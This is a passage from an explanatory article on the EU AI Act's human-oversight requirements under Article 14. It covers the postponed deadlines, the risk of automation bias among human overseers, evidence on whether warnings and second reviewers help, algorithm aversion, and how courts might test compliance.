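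*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by then. The rest were still in development.

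Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness will achieve much. A provider could treat the duty to raise awareness as met by a notice in the instructions. The duty also falls on the provider, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and accountability. The Act requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but the clause does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both the provider and the organisation should have to take measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

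The experiments support doubts about whether notices work. Reminders to verify did not significantly help Skitka's students, and most of the Berlin participants who had only received a warning still missed the first failure. Lessons about the two kinds of error helped more, but only against commission errors.

Warnings given during use also have a mixed record. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla added more prominent alerts in a recall of two million cars in December 2023, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into that update four months later.

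Article 14 also requires that when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but those pairs worked side by side. Separate checks might work better, especially if each person examines the evidence before seeing the system's match.

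Pressure to avoid automation bias could also lead people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers may find it safest to encourage doubt about their own systems, and that wrongly rejecting advice would harm users and the people they decide about. The Act names no psychological bias other than automation bias, so it contains no duty to guard against algorithm aversion.

Enforcement will be difficult in either direction. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when overseers recognise automation bias as an open challenge. A court usually looks at one decision, and a single wrong decision can't show a tendency. The right answer may also be in dispute, as when an employer and a software company disagree about what makes a shortlist fair.

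Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time an overseer spent on each case. They suggest that it might be ideal to test every oversight arrangement for the bias by experiment, but lawmakers are unlikely to require anything so expensive. Planting test cases in ordinary work would be cheaper.
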